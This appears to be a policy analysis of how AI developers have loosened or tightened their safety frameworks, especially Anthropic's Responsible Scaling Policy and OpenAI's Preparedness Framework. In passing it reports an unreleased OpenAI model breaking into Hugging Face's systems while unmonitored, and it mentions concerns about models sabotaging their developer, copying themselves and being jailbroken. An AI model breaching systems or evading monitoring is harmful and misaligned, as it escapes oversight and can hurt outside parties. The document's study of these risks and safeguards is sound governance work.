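Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, tested this by comparing the two kinds of school before and after the reform. Macartney then compared the change in fifth grade with the change in fourth grade, to remove other trends that affected one kind of school more than the other. Fifth-grade scores were higher in the schools that ended at fifth grade, by 4.7 to 5.9 percent of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary). The advantage over schools that ended at sixth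 grade was 3.9 to 5.6 percent of a standard deviation.

These effects are sizable, since earlier research attributes 8 to 15 percent of a standard deviation to differences between teachers. More than half of the effect seems to come from effort, and principals also moved teachers between grades. The method could mislead if something else changed in the fifth grade of only one kind of school, but the result remained when Macartney checked for families changing schools, differences between towns and countryside, and later reforms.

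In Macartney's model, a rising target gives teachers no reason to hold back if an extra point this year raises next year's score by as much as it raises next year's target. Suppose it raises the target by 0.9 points. If pupils remember most of what they learned, it might also raise next year's score by 0.8 points, leaving the teachers only 0.1 points worse off. Safeguards also differ in how much they cost to keep up. A developer that has built a secure data centre can keep much of the benefit at modest extra cost, whereas a filter that slows every answer and turns away some legitimate customers costs money every year. A ratchet would therefore discourage the filter more than the data centre.

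### Remedies

Lancashire's cotton mills show that employers can refrain from cutting piece rates. Workers and firms there negotiated lists of standard rates that gave workers a share of the gains from new techniques. According to *When Piece Rates Work*, a history of the arrangement, firms did not cut the rates and workers did not hold back effort. Community standards enforced the lists, and both sides had reasons to keep competition out.

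That seems to conflict with the finding that competition almost removes the ratchet effect. Carmichael and MacLeod even argue that competition makes rate cuts inevitable. The findings probably differ because Carmichael and MacLeod study new techniques, while Charness and colleagues study hidden ability. A worker can take a skill to another employer, but a firm that has seen a new technique can teach it to anyone. Many safeguards are techniques, so competition between developers may reduce the ratchet effect less than the laboratory results suggest.

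A regulator can make a weaker promise by fixing the standard until a set review date. With the numbers used earlier, a manager whose target is revised every year keeps about 17 percent of the bonus for a lasting improvement. If the planner revises the target only every five years, using average output over the period, the manager keeps about 55 percent. But if the planner looks only at the year before the review, an extra unit in that year costs the manager more than 2.7 times what it earns, so the manager will cut output that year.

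Long review periods also let a standard go out of date. Five years might suit an electricity company, but leading AI models change within months. A regulator could fix the duty for a year or two and keep a separate power to raise it sooner if a new danger appears, as long as it doesn't use that power just because a developer has done well.

Another remedy is to set targets from other people's results. The business school IESE (2015) reports on a five-year study of a company with hundreds of branches, which found that target setting worked best when it took account of how employees in similar roles had performed. The earlier formula shows why. If each branch's target moves with the average surplus of 20 branches, an extra unit from one branch raises its own target by only a twentieth as much as before, and the manager keeps about 96 percent of the reward instead of 17 percent.

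This works less well for AI because so few companies build the most capable models. With four companies, each would keep about 79 percent, and four can agree to hold back together more easily than hundreds of branches can. Under a standard based on peers, one developer's new safeguard also raises its rivals' costs. That may encourage a leader to improve, but it gives the others a reason to argue that the safeguard is unnecessary. The European Union's code of practice has a peer element of this kind because it refers developers to the state of the art.

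Soviet reformers tried paying managers to disclose what their factories could produce. Weitzman's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* analyses one such scheme, in which the bonus depends on both how ambitious the target is and how well the manager fulfils it. Suppose a manager proposes a target and earns 3 roubles for each unit in it, then gains 2 for each unit produced above it or loses 4 for each unit below it. The table shows the bonus for a manager who expects to make 100 units.

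| Target the manager proposes | Bonus for the target | Adjustment after making 100 units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 240 | +40 | 280 |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 120 | 360 | −80 | 280 |

Managers earn the most by setting an honest target, because a unit they promise and produce earns a larger bonus than one produced above the target, and the penalty for missing a promised unit is larger still. A similar reward could reduce under-pledging by AI developers. But if planners use an honest target to set harder terms the following year, managers again have a reason to hide capacity. A regulator that rewards disclosure must therefore also limit how it uses the information.

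### When a safety standard would have this effect

A safety standard gives developers a reason to hold back when outsiders can see their practice, good practice raises their later duty, and that duty is burdensome to meet. They have no such reason if any of these conditions fails.

An automatic ratchet is designed to raise the duty as practice improves. Lawmakers can have the same effect without writing a ratchet into law if they base each new standard on what the most careful company already does. That company would then have reason to regret being open about its voluntary safeguards, even though no rule had mentioned them.

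A developer can also respond by hiding a safeguard instead of dropping it, much as the Levi's workers hid inventory. The public would still get the protection, but nobody outside the company could check the safeguard or learn from it. An automatic ratchet therefore works against laws that require developers to publish what they do.

The cost condition matters most for experiments. Suppose a new safeguard costs $10 million a year to run and has a one in three chance of working. If it works, it is worth $25 million a year to the developer, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The developer learns after a year whether it works, and discounts the future at 10 percent.

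| What the developer must do if the safeguard fails | Expected value of trying it |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it may drop the safeguard | $48 million |
| Keep it for two more years | $37 million |
| Keep it for ever | −$18 million |

Under a permanent ratchet, the developer would never run the trial and would lose a safeguard that might have worked. A two-year obligation would make the trial less valuable but still well worth running. The obligation would also stop the developer from dropping a safeguard as soon as it became inconvenient.

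## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, tested version by version

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its 2023 safety framework eight times. Most revisions loosened some commitments and tightened others. The largest, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause when safeguards are not ready. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met a threshold for AI-driven research. The old policy would probably have required protection against theft by states at that threshold. Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models, although its policy no longer committed it to pause.

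The questions that French and Belgian judges ask about environmental rules also work for a safety framework: what the developer promised before, what it promises now, whether any weakening is significant, what reason the developer gave, and what it offered in exchange. This section compares each version with the one just before it, as Belgian judges do.

### Version 2.0: looser tests and a wider escape clause

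The first version committed Anthropic to test its models every three months, using tests chosen in advance. It also called for a sixfold margin between a current model and the next capability threshold, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. In October 2024, version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, let staff change the tests and dropped the fixed margin. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that frequent testing had crowded out better testing and nobody could yet estimate the margin with confidence.

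The margin was meant to stop a model from crossing a threshold between tests. Anthropic fully retests a model once its effective compute has grown fourfold, so a model three times below a threshold can cross it before the next test, but one six times below can't. The later text instead lets a designated officer limit further training when a model is just below a threshold.

Anthropic also disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, replaced some of the specified tasks, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests around the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal in every case and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking. It then extended the deadline to six months. The breaches were small, and Anthropic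 published them itself, but a reviewer should still be suspicious when a developer relaxes the rules it has just broken.

Version 2.0 also removed a trigger for stronger safeguards. A model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have needed them under the first version, but now needed only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought this ability was dangerous enough at the level it had specified. In exchange, Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, promised written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and expanded outside consultation. Together, these changes look like a defensible trade.

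The change to the escape clause is harder to defend. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund point out that from version 2.0, the trigger was that another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The clause also required that this pose a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic then lowered its safeguards, it had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

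That change turned an exception for a near-apocalypse into one for ordinary competition. It was probably the most significant loosening in version 2.0, but the changelog doesn't include it among the "most notable changes" or give a reason for it.

### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: changes just before the rules applied

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covers basic precautions. ASL-3 adds protection against misuse and against theft of the model by most non-state attackers. The old policy reserved ASL-4 for stronger threats, including states. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, after amending the policy twice that spring.

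In version 2.1, published in March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models that needed the level below. It said that thresholds do not come in neat groups, and promised instead to review all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for weapons and split the one for AI research in two. The loss was small because these additions did much of what the old promise was meant to do.

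Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, the same month as the ASL-3 safeguards, and narrowed the security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision extended that exclusion to every insider who had access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic called the number capable of theft relatively small but gave no figure, and described the revision as minor.

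For biological weapons, Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. For AI research, it was more worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside. The biological argument has a gap, because an employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. In exchange, Anthropic offered only a general commitment to strengthen these protections on the way to higher levels.

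Karnofsky later wrote that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed it should protect the weights even from technical employees with authorised access to them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. The amendment may therefore have settled an ambiguity, but it chose the easier interpretation days before the standard applied. A court would most likely have questioned this revision more than any other.

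### What version 3.0 removed

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place, it first had to find temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If it could not, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It also had to pause training of any equally or more capable model until its security met the standard.

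These detailed duties covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic had already reached by 2026. For higher levels, the commitment to pause was implied. The policy described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It listed ASL-4 security as the minimum for a model that dramatically accelerates AI research, so a developer that couldn't provide that security would have had to stop.

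Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced most of this on 24 February.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more dangerous model | No training or deployment | Anthropic may go ahead and explain why; it promises delay only in some competitive situations |
| Theft by states, once AI greatly speeds up AI research | Anthropic must protect against it | A recommendation for the whole industry; Anthropic promises ambitious security research |
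| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable | No separate threshold |
| A model that helps novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards or stronger ones |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered by the weapons thresholds | Not covered |

The fourth row is a small non-regression rule. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, and adds that the specific measures may change as long as they stay at least as robust, which makes this an outcome-level rule. Its weakness is that Anthropic judges what counts as equally robust, and its board can still repeal the clause.

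The fall in the first two rows is significant by any ordinary standard. The Belgian Council of State regards cancelling a scheduled safeguard as a loss, even before the safeguard takes effect. A court that looked only at current practice might find no loss, because no existing safeguard became weaker when the policy changed. But an if-then commitment gives very little protection if a developer can drop it without consequence before its condition is met.

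Anthropic cited ambiguous test results, governments' limited interest in regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. The policy itself relies mainly on the argument that a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind its competitors.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. RAND found its fifth and highest security level out of reach, but Williams and Freund equate ASL-4 with RAND's fourth level. The old policy named ASL-4 as the minimum and said only that something higher might be necessary, so RAND's finding is better evidence for dropping the possible higher requirement than for dropping the ASL-4 minimum. The main support for dropping the minimum is Karnofsky's judgment that Anthropic could not defend its weights against state-backed attackers within about two years unless it paused, perhaps for years, or accepted limits on its business with a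 similar effect. That judgment may well be right, but Anthropic published no comparable analysis of what a partial improvement would require.

### What Anthropic offered in exchange

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover all its public models and some internal ones, estimate the overall risk, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies on the argument that its models add little to a danger rivals already create, its board and its separate body of trustees must both approve the report. Version 3.0 also introduced a Roadmap of public, non-binding safety goals and a promise that Anthropic will try to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost.

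These additions have had practical effects. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks and comparing its results with those of outside hunters who earn rewards for reporting them.

Still, the judges in the French lakes case looked for a substitute that protected the same wetlands. Version 3.0 fails that standard, because disclosing in a Risk Report that spies might steal a model doesn't stop them from stealing it. A Belgian court would put more weight on the reasons for the change. It might accept the argument from competition but ask, as in the Brussels car ban case, whether Anthropic could have found a narrower exception.

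### Why the escape clause complicates the verdict

Version 2.2 already contained a narrower exception, which would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a careless rival caught up. Anthropic cited the same danger in justifying version 3.0. The old commitment was therefore weaker than many people believed, and version 3.0 weakened it less than it seemed to. Williams and Freund were less worried than others about losing the commitment to pause, partly for this reason and partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

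But Anthropic didn't use the clause. Version 3.0 says the situation the clause describes "has not yet arisen", so in February 2026 the full commitment was still in force. Using the clause would also have required Anthropic to publicly admit the risk and lobby for regulation. Anthropic avoided both conditions by rewriting the policy.

The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are. Under version 2.2, the strict duties applied unless a rival was careless. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier has strong safeguards. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that rivals are clearly careless, a 20 percent chance that they are clearly careful or far behind, and a 60 percent chance that Anthropic cannot tell. The strict duties would apply 80 percent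 of the time under the old wording and 20 percent under the new one. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to decide.

How far version 3.0 retreated therefore depends on the baseline. It was a very large retreat from what the public thought Anthropic had promised, and a smaller but still significant one from the actual text of version 2.2. Measured against the first version, which made an exception only for emergencies, the retreat had begun sixteen months earlier in a footnote. An auditor who compared each version only with the previous one would have had to catch that footnote in 2024.

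### The arguments over version 3.0

Karnofsky's main defence is that rigid promises had distorted Anthropic's work. He says they created pressure to find that models were below the threshold. They also distorted planning, because the ASL-4 goals were so daunting that staff could either bet on approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the deadline came late. Karnofsky had wanted the policy to set ambitious but achievable targets, as it had for defences against jailbreaks, and says a voluntary pause was never a central aim.

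Karnofsky would prefer that people judge each revision on its merits rather than presume that any loosening is bad. Had he expected that presumption, he would have wanted a less ambitious first design. He accepts that revisions should meet some resistance, and version 3.0 met plenty. He began pushing for it in February 2025 and needed a year. This suggests that even a policy the board can amend at will is fairly hard to change in practice. But outsiders couldn't see that resistance and had no part in the decision.

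Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a simpler norm under which a company should not weaken a policy just as it begins to apply. Version 2.2 plainly breaches this norm. The norm is appealing because outsiders can check dates much more easily than they can judge whether a security measure is necessary. A developer could still correct mistakes if it did so early.

Developers often discover what is wrong with a requirement only when they try to meet it. A strict version of the norm would have made Anthropic delay its model or claim to meet a standard that its own staff read in different ways. On version 3.0, Karnofsky responds that he wanted the change sooner, and that waiting until the last moment would have encouraged other companies to drop their commitments too. He partly agrees with Greenblatt, since both prefer an early revision to a late one.

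The norm needs a notice period to settle such cases. Version 3.0 came about eight and a half months before Anthropic determined that it had met the AI research threshold. With six months' notice, the loosening would have taken effect before that determination. With a year's notice, the duty to protect against states would still have been in force in November 2026, assuming that the old and new definitions of the threshold agree. In February, leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years, so the company was revising a rule that it thought could soon apply.

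Williams and Freund, who published their assessment through the research organisation GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to accept it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because the company would not have kept the promise. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. Neither would have required rivals to do the same. This is a strong objection to version 3.0, because competition does not explain why Anthropic left out commitments that would barely have slowed it down.

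Others, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, saw the revision as a breach of trust. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The company may also have benefited from that impression. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, some people took jobs partly because of a commitment that Anthropic later withdrew. Showing that the new policy is better does not answer the critics' complaint, since a better policy can still break a promise. The revision also gives readers less reason to believe that the remaining commitments, including "maintain or improve", will last.

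### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for most of the changes.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Clarifies the AI research threshold; says Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy does not cover | Slightly looser threshold; no new duty |
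| 3.2 (29 April) | Trustees can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Narrows the AI research threshold; fewer employees see the full Risk Report; Anthropic must disclose every redaction | Mixed |

The weapons threshold shows how hard it can be to tell loosening from tightening. Version 3.0 covered a model that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowers the required destructiveness to about that of COVID-19, but raises the required capability, since the model must be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists. Only someone with the test results could tell whether a model would reach the new threshold sooner or later than the old one.

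The AI research threshold has changed even more. Version 2.2 set it at two years of average progress made in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth in one would be 35², or roughly a thousandfold. Version 3.0 kept the standard of two years' progress in one but left out the calculation. Some readers then took it to mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity, a reading that Version 3.1 ruled out. AI would probably double productivity before it doubled the pace of progress, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

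Version 3.4 went further. If AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to the usual pace, they have doubled progress compared with a world without them. This does not meet the threshold, because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend is not good evidence of that. This reasoning is sensible, and a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost would still meet the threshold by another route. But the change narrowed the interpretation of a threshold that the company was approaching.

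Version 3.4 also allows Anthropic to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, who still get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change slightly weakens a check, because version 3.0 relied on employees to object if Anthropic withheld too much from the public version. To compensate, Anthropic must now disclose each redaction. It says its previous report already did this, so the new duty turns an existing practice into a commitment.

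### November 2026: a pause without a promise

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the AI research threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A safety report dated the day before stated that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

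The distinction may matter in practice because Version 3.4 requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If only future models will cross it, that duty may not apply yet.

The determination supports Karnofsky's claim that a lighter penalty leads to more honest assessments. Under version 2.2, the same finding would probably have forced Anthropic to secure its weights against states or stop. Under version 3.4 the consequences were much lighter, and Anthropic announced the finding even though it had adopted a narrower definition four months earlier that could have served as an excuse not to make it. However, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that hides a major risk from investors can face lawsuits, so the law on share offerings may have encouraged candour as much as the new policy did.

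On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary steps. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

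Anthropic's delay was a milder version of one it had stopped promising. The old policy would have kept it from training such a model until it could protect the weights against states, while the new delay lasts as long as Anthropic chooses. In February, Karnofsky had doubted that any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety framework. Nine months later Anthropic slowed down, although not because its framework required it. People who had read version 3.0 as a decision to race regardless were wrong in at least this case.

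These steps don't show that the old promise was unnecessary. Anthropic has more employees and leaders committed to safety than most companies, and it had a reason to set an example because Amodei was using the steps to argue for legislation. The release pause was also only days old in early December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. A promise is meant to help when the company otherwise wouldn't do the right thing. Rivals also couldn't have planned around a delay that Anthropic revealed only afterwards, while a promise tells them in advance what a company will do, which could make them more willing to slow down themselves.

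Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise these steps over time. An automatic ratchet would have made the 14-day wait permanent as soon as Anthropic tried it, which might have discouraged the company from trying it. Without any one-way rule, Anthropic can experiment freely, but it can also drop the wait as soon as two weeks seems too long.

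## How other AI developers have revised their frameworks

When revising their safety frameworks, most AI developers have loosened more commitments than they tightened, and they have rarely listed every change. By September 2026, seven of the twelve developers with frameworks had published more than one version. Anthropic had published nine, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver two each. A strict non-regression rule would have blocked part of every revision that Zhu traced, including some that added far more than they removed.

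### How Zhu classified the changes

Zhu examined twelve revisions by these seven companies. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, with wording from "must" down to "may". For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for the passage in the new version that covers the same subject, then searched the new version for commitments with no counterpart in the old one. This gave 710 commitments to classify.

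A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how binding the wording is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but renumbering a section is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because such a list defines what the commitment covers, while dropping one from a list of examples is not. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another.

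In the table, "loosened" means the developer weakened or removed a commitment, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Only eight of the 230 were moves. The last column gives the share of all material changes, including additions, that the developer did not fully identify in its account of the revision.

| Revision | Existing commitments materially changed | Loosened | Added | Not fully identified |
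|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 and February 2026 | 117 | 103 (88%) | 48 | 62% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 32 | 30 (94%) | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 23 | 17 (74%) | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 11 | 48% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 13 | 9 (69%) | 8 | 86% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 57 | 67% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 15 | 11 (73%) | 9 | 71% |
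| xAI, four revisions, 2025–26 | 66 | 43 (65%) | 22 | No account |
| Total | 306 | 230 (75%) | 173 | 64% |

Loosening changes were not a majority in Meta's revision, Google DeepMind's of April 2026, or xAI's of December 2025, which loosened one commitment and tightened three. Across all the companies, most changes loosened commitments, and leaving out any one company keeps that share between 67 and 78 percent. Leaving out changes that both loosened and tightened commitments lowers the overall share to 70 percent.

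A third of the 173 additions come from Meta. Counting additions and losses separately can mislead. If a developer replaces several detailed commitments with a new procedure, the table shows several losses and one gain, even if the procedure protects people better.

### Vague accounts more than silent ones

Zhu also asked whether someone reading only the developer's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. For 118 of these, or 30 percent, the developer gave no indication of the change. For another 134, it mentioned the relevant group of commitments but not how the specific commitment had changed. Together, these make up the 64 percent in the table.

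Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It described this change vaguely, as "adjusting the update cadence".

Developers failed to fully identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened their frameworks, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them. They left out similar shares of both entirely (33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings), so the difference seems to be that they describe weakenings more vaguely. This is milder than "silent revision" suggests, but it leaves readers almost as unsure of what a company still promises.

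A long explanation doesn't necessarily identify every change. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its framework ran to about 14,000 words but did not fully identify two thirds of the changes. Stelling and colleagues cite the same revision as evidence that developers can revise their frameworks openly. Both assessments are fair, because Anthropic argued at length for its main change but did not list the smaller ones. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish their reasons for revisions. The requirement has not visibly improved matters, though eight revisions are too few to judge its effect.

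### How far to trust the figures

Claude models helped with the first round of classification and carried out the later checks, while Zhu settled the disputed cases. No other person classified the changes independently. Anthropic made the models, and its framework is among those assessed, so a bias the models share could have gone unnoticed.

Two other Claude models classified a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's final classification was 0.92 (1 is perfect) on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The finding that 75 percent of changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the finding about disclosure. The disclosure figure also depends on what is counted as one unit. If a whole section counts as announced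 when the developer identified any one change in it, the share not fully identified falls from 64 to 49 percent.

The count gives every change the same weight, so Microsoft's move to less frequent reviews counts as much as a company's decision to stop promising outside tests. A weaker text also doesn't prove weaker practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer might improve its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse.

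### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, labelled it a beta, and replaced it in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It also dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Instead, it would work with outside evaluators if it decided that a release warranted deeper testing and such testing was available. OpenAI listed twelve changes but did not mention this one. The new framework also introduced formal reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and made AI self-improvement a separate category.

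The most debated change is a clause about competitors in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework has two capability thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, while a "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has released a model at either level without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

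Suppose OpenAI's protection is at level 5 and a careless rival's is at level 2. OpenAI could then reduce its own to just above 2. The requirement to stay above the rival prevents two companies from endlessly undercutting each other, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful company with a dangerous model. The condition about overall risk should prevent most such reductions. However, several companies could each truthfully claim to add only a little to an existing danger, and together they might add a lot.

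Other developers have similar provisions. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a release would add to the risk competitors have already created, which the previous version did not. Meta's threshold covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard lowers the baseline for the rest. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes the opposing view that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

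Zhu counts OpenAI's clause as an announced weakening because it appears in the list of changes. That is generous, because someone who read only that list would not learn that OpenAI could lower its requirements. OpenAI described the change there as clarifying its "focus on marginal risk" and outlining how it would maintain responsible safeguards if another company released a dangerous system.

### When a model reached OpenAI's highest threshold

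If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, noted that OpenAI had not specified them in 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical hacking abilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September.

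Meanwhile, OpenAI's practice became stricter than its written framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for models meant for release. The company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and kept many tasks involving Astra suspended until they met new security requirements. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

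Some training of Astra continued under the new controls. This was consistent with the duty to halt only if those controls count as adequate safeguards for a Critical model, and OpenAI itself decides whether they do.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, set out early guidelines for the evidence OpenAI should have before continuing a major training run. OpenAI said in it that it was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explained the company's current safeguards.

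A non-regression rule limited to the framework's text would not protect the new monitoring, because OpenAI introduced it outside the framework. An automatic ratchet would protect it, but OpenAI would then have to keep bearing its cost. The duty to halt is easier to assess. If OpenAI just deleted the duty now, it would be loosening a rule after a model had triggered it. But if the new framework specifies adequate safeguards for Critical models, OpenAI could drop the duty without weakening anything, because the halt was only meant to last until those safeguards were specified.

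### Google DeepMind's missing figure

In February 2025, Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model would reach the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The new version of this one dropped the 2x figure and replaced "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates".

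The removed figure was only an example, and "substantially" might mean less than a doubling, so the threshold did not necessarily rise. Removing the dates creates a clearer problem, because a developer that may choose its "historical" period can treat an acceleration that has already begun as normal. Suppose AI progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024, 2 units a year from 2025 to 2027, and 3 units in 2028. The 2028 rate is three times the average for 2020 to 2024, but only about 2.2 times the average for 2020 to 2027 and 1.5 times the average for 2025 to 2027.

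Another edit, which may matter more than either, narrows the threshold from a model that "can" be used to accelerate development to one that "has been used" to do so. The threshold now applies only after progress has sped up, whereas the old wording let Google DeepMind act when it discovered the ability.

Stelling and colleagues lowered several of Google DeepMind's scores after this revision. The company had promised that it "will" update its safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough), but now says it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. It also removed the list of evidence it would use to monitor released models and replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function".

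By contrast, Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, mostly strengthened its commitments. The company tightened ten existing commitments, weakened six and added eleven. In its account of the changes, it fully identified eight of the ten improvements but none of the six weakenings.

### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI has never published a list of changes or an explanation for any of its four revisions. They contain 88 material changes, including additions, which Zhu left out of the disclosure figures because there was no account to examine. Counting them as unidentified would raise the overall share from 64 to about 71 percent.

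Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February 2025 draft with the August 2025 version. In February, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations. By August, it said only that it "may" give qualified outside testers unredacted versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. xAI's scores fell for outside verification, emergency procedures and information sharing.

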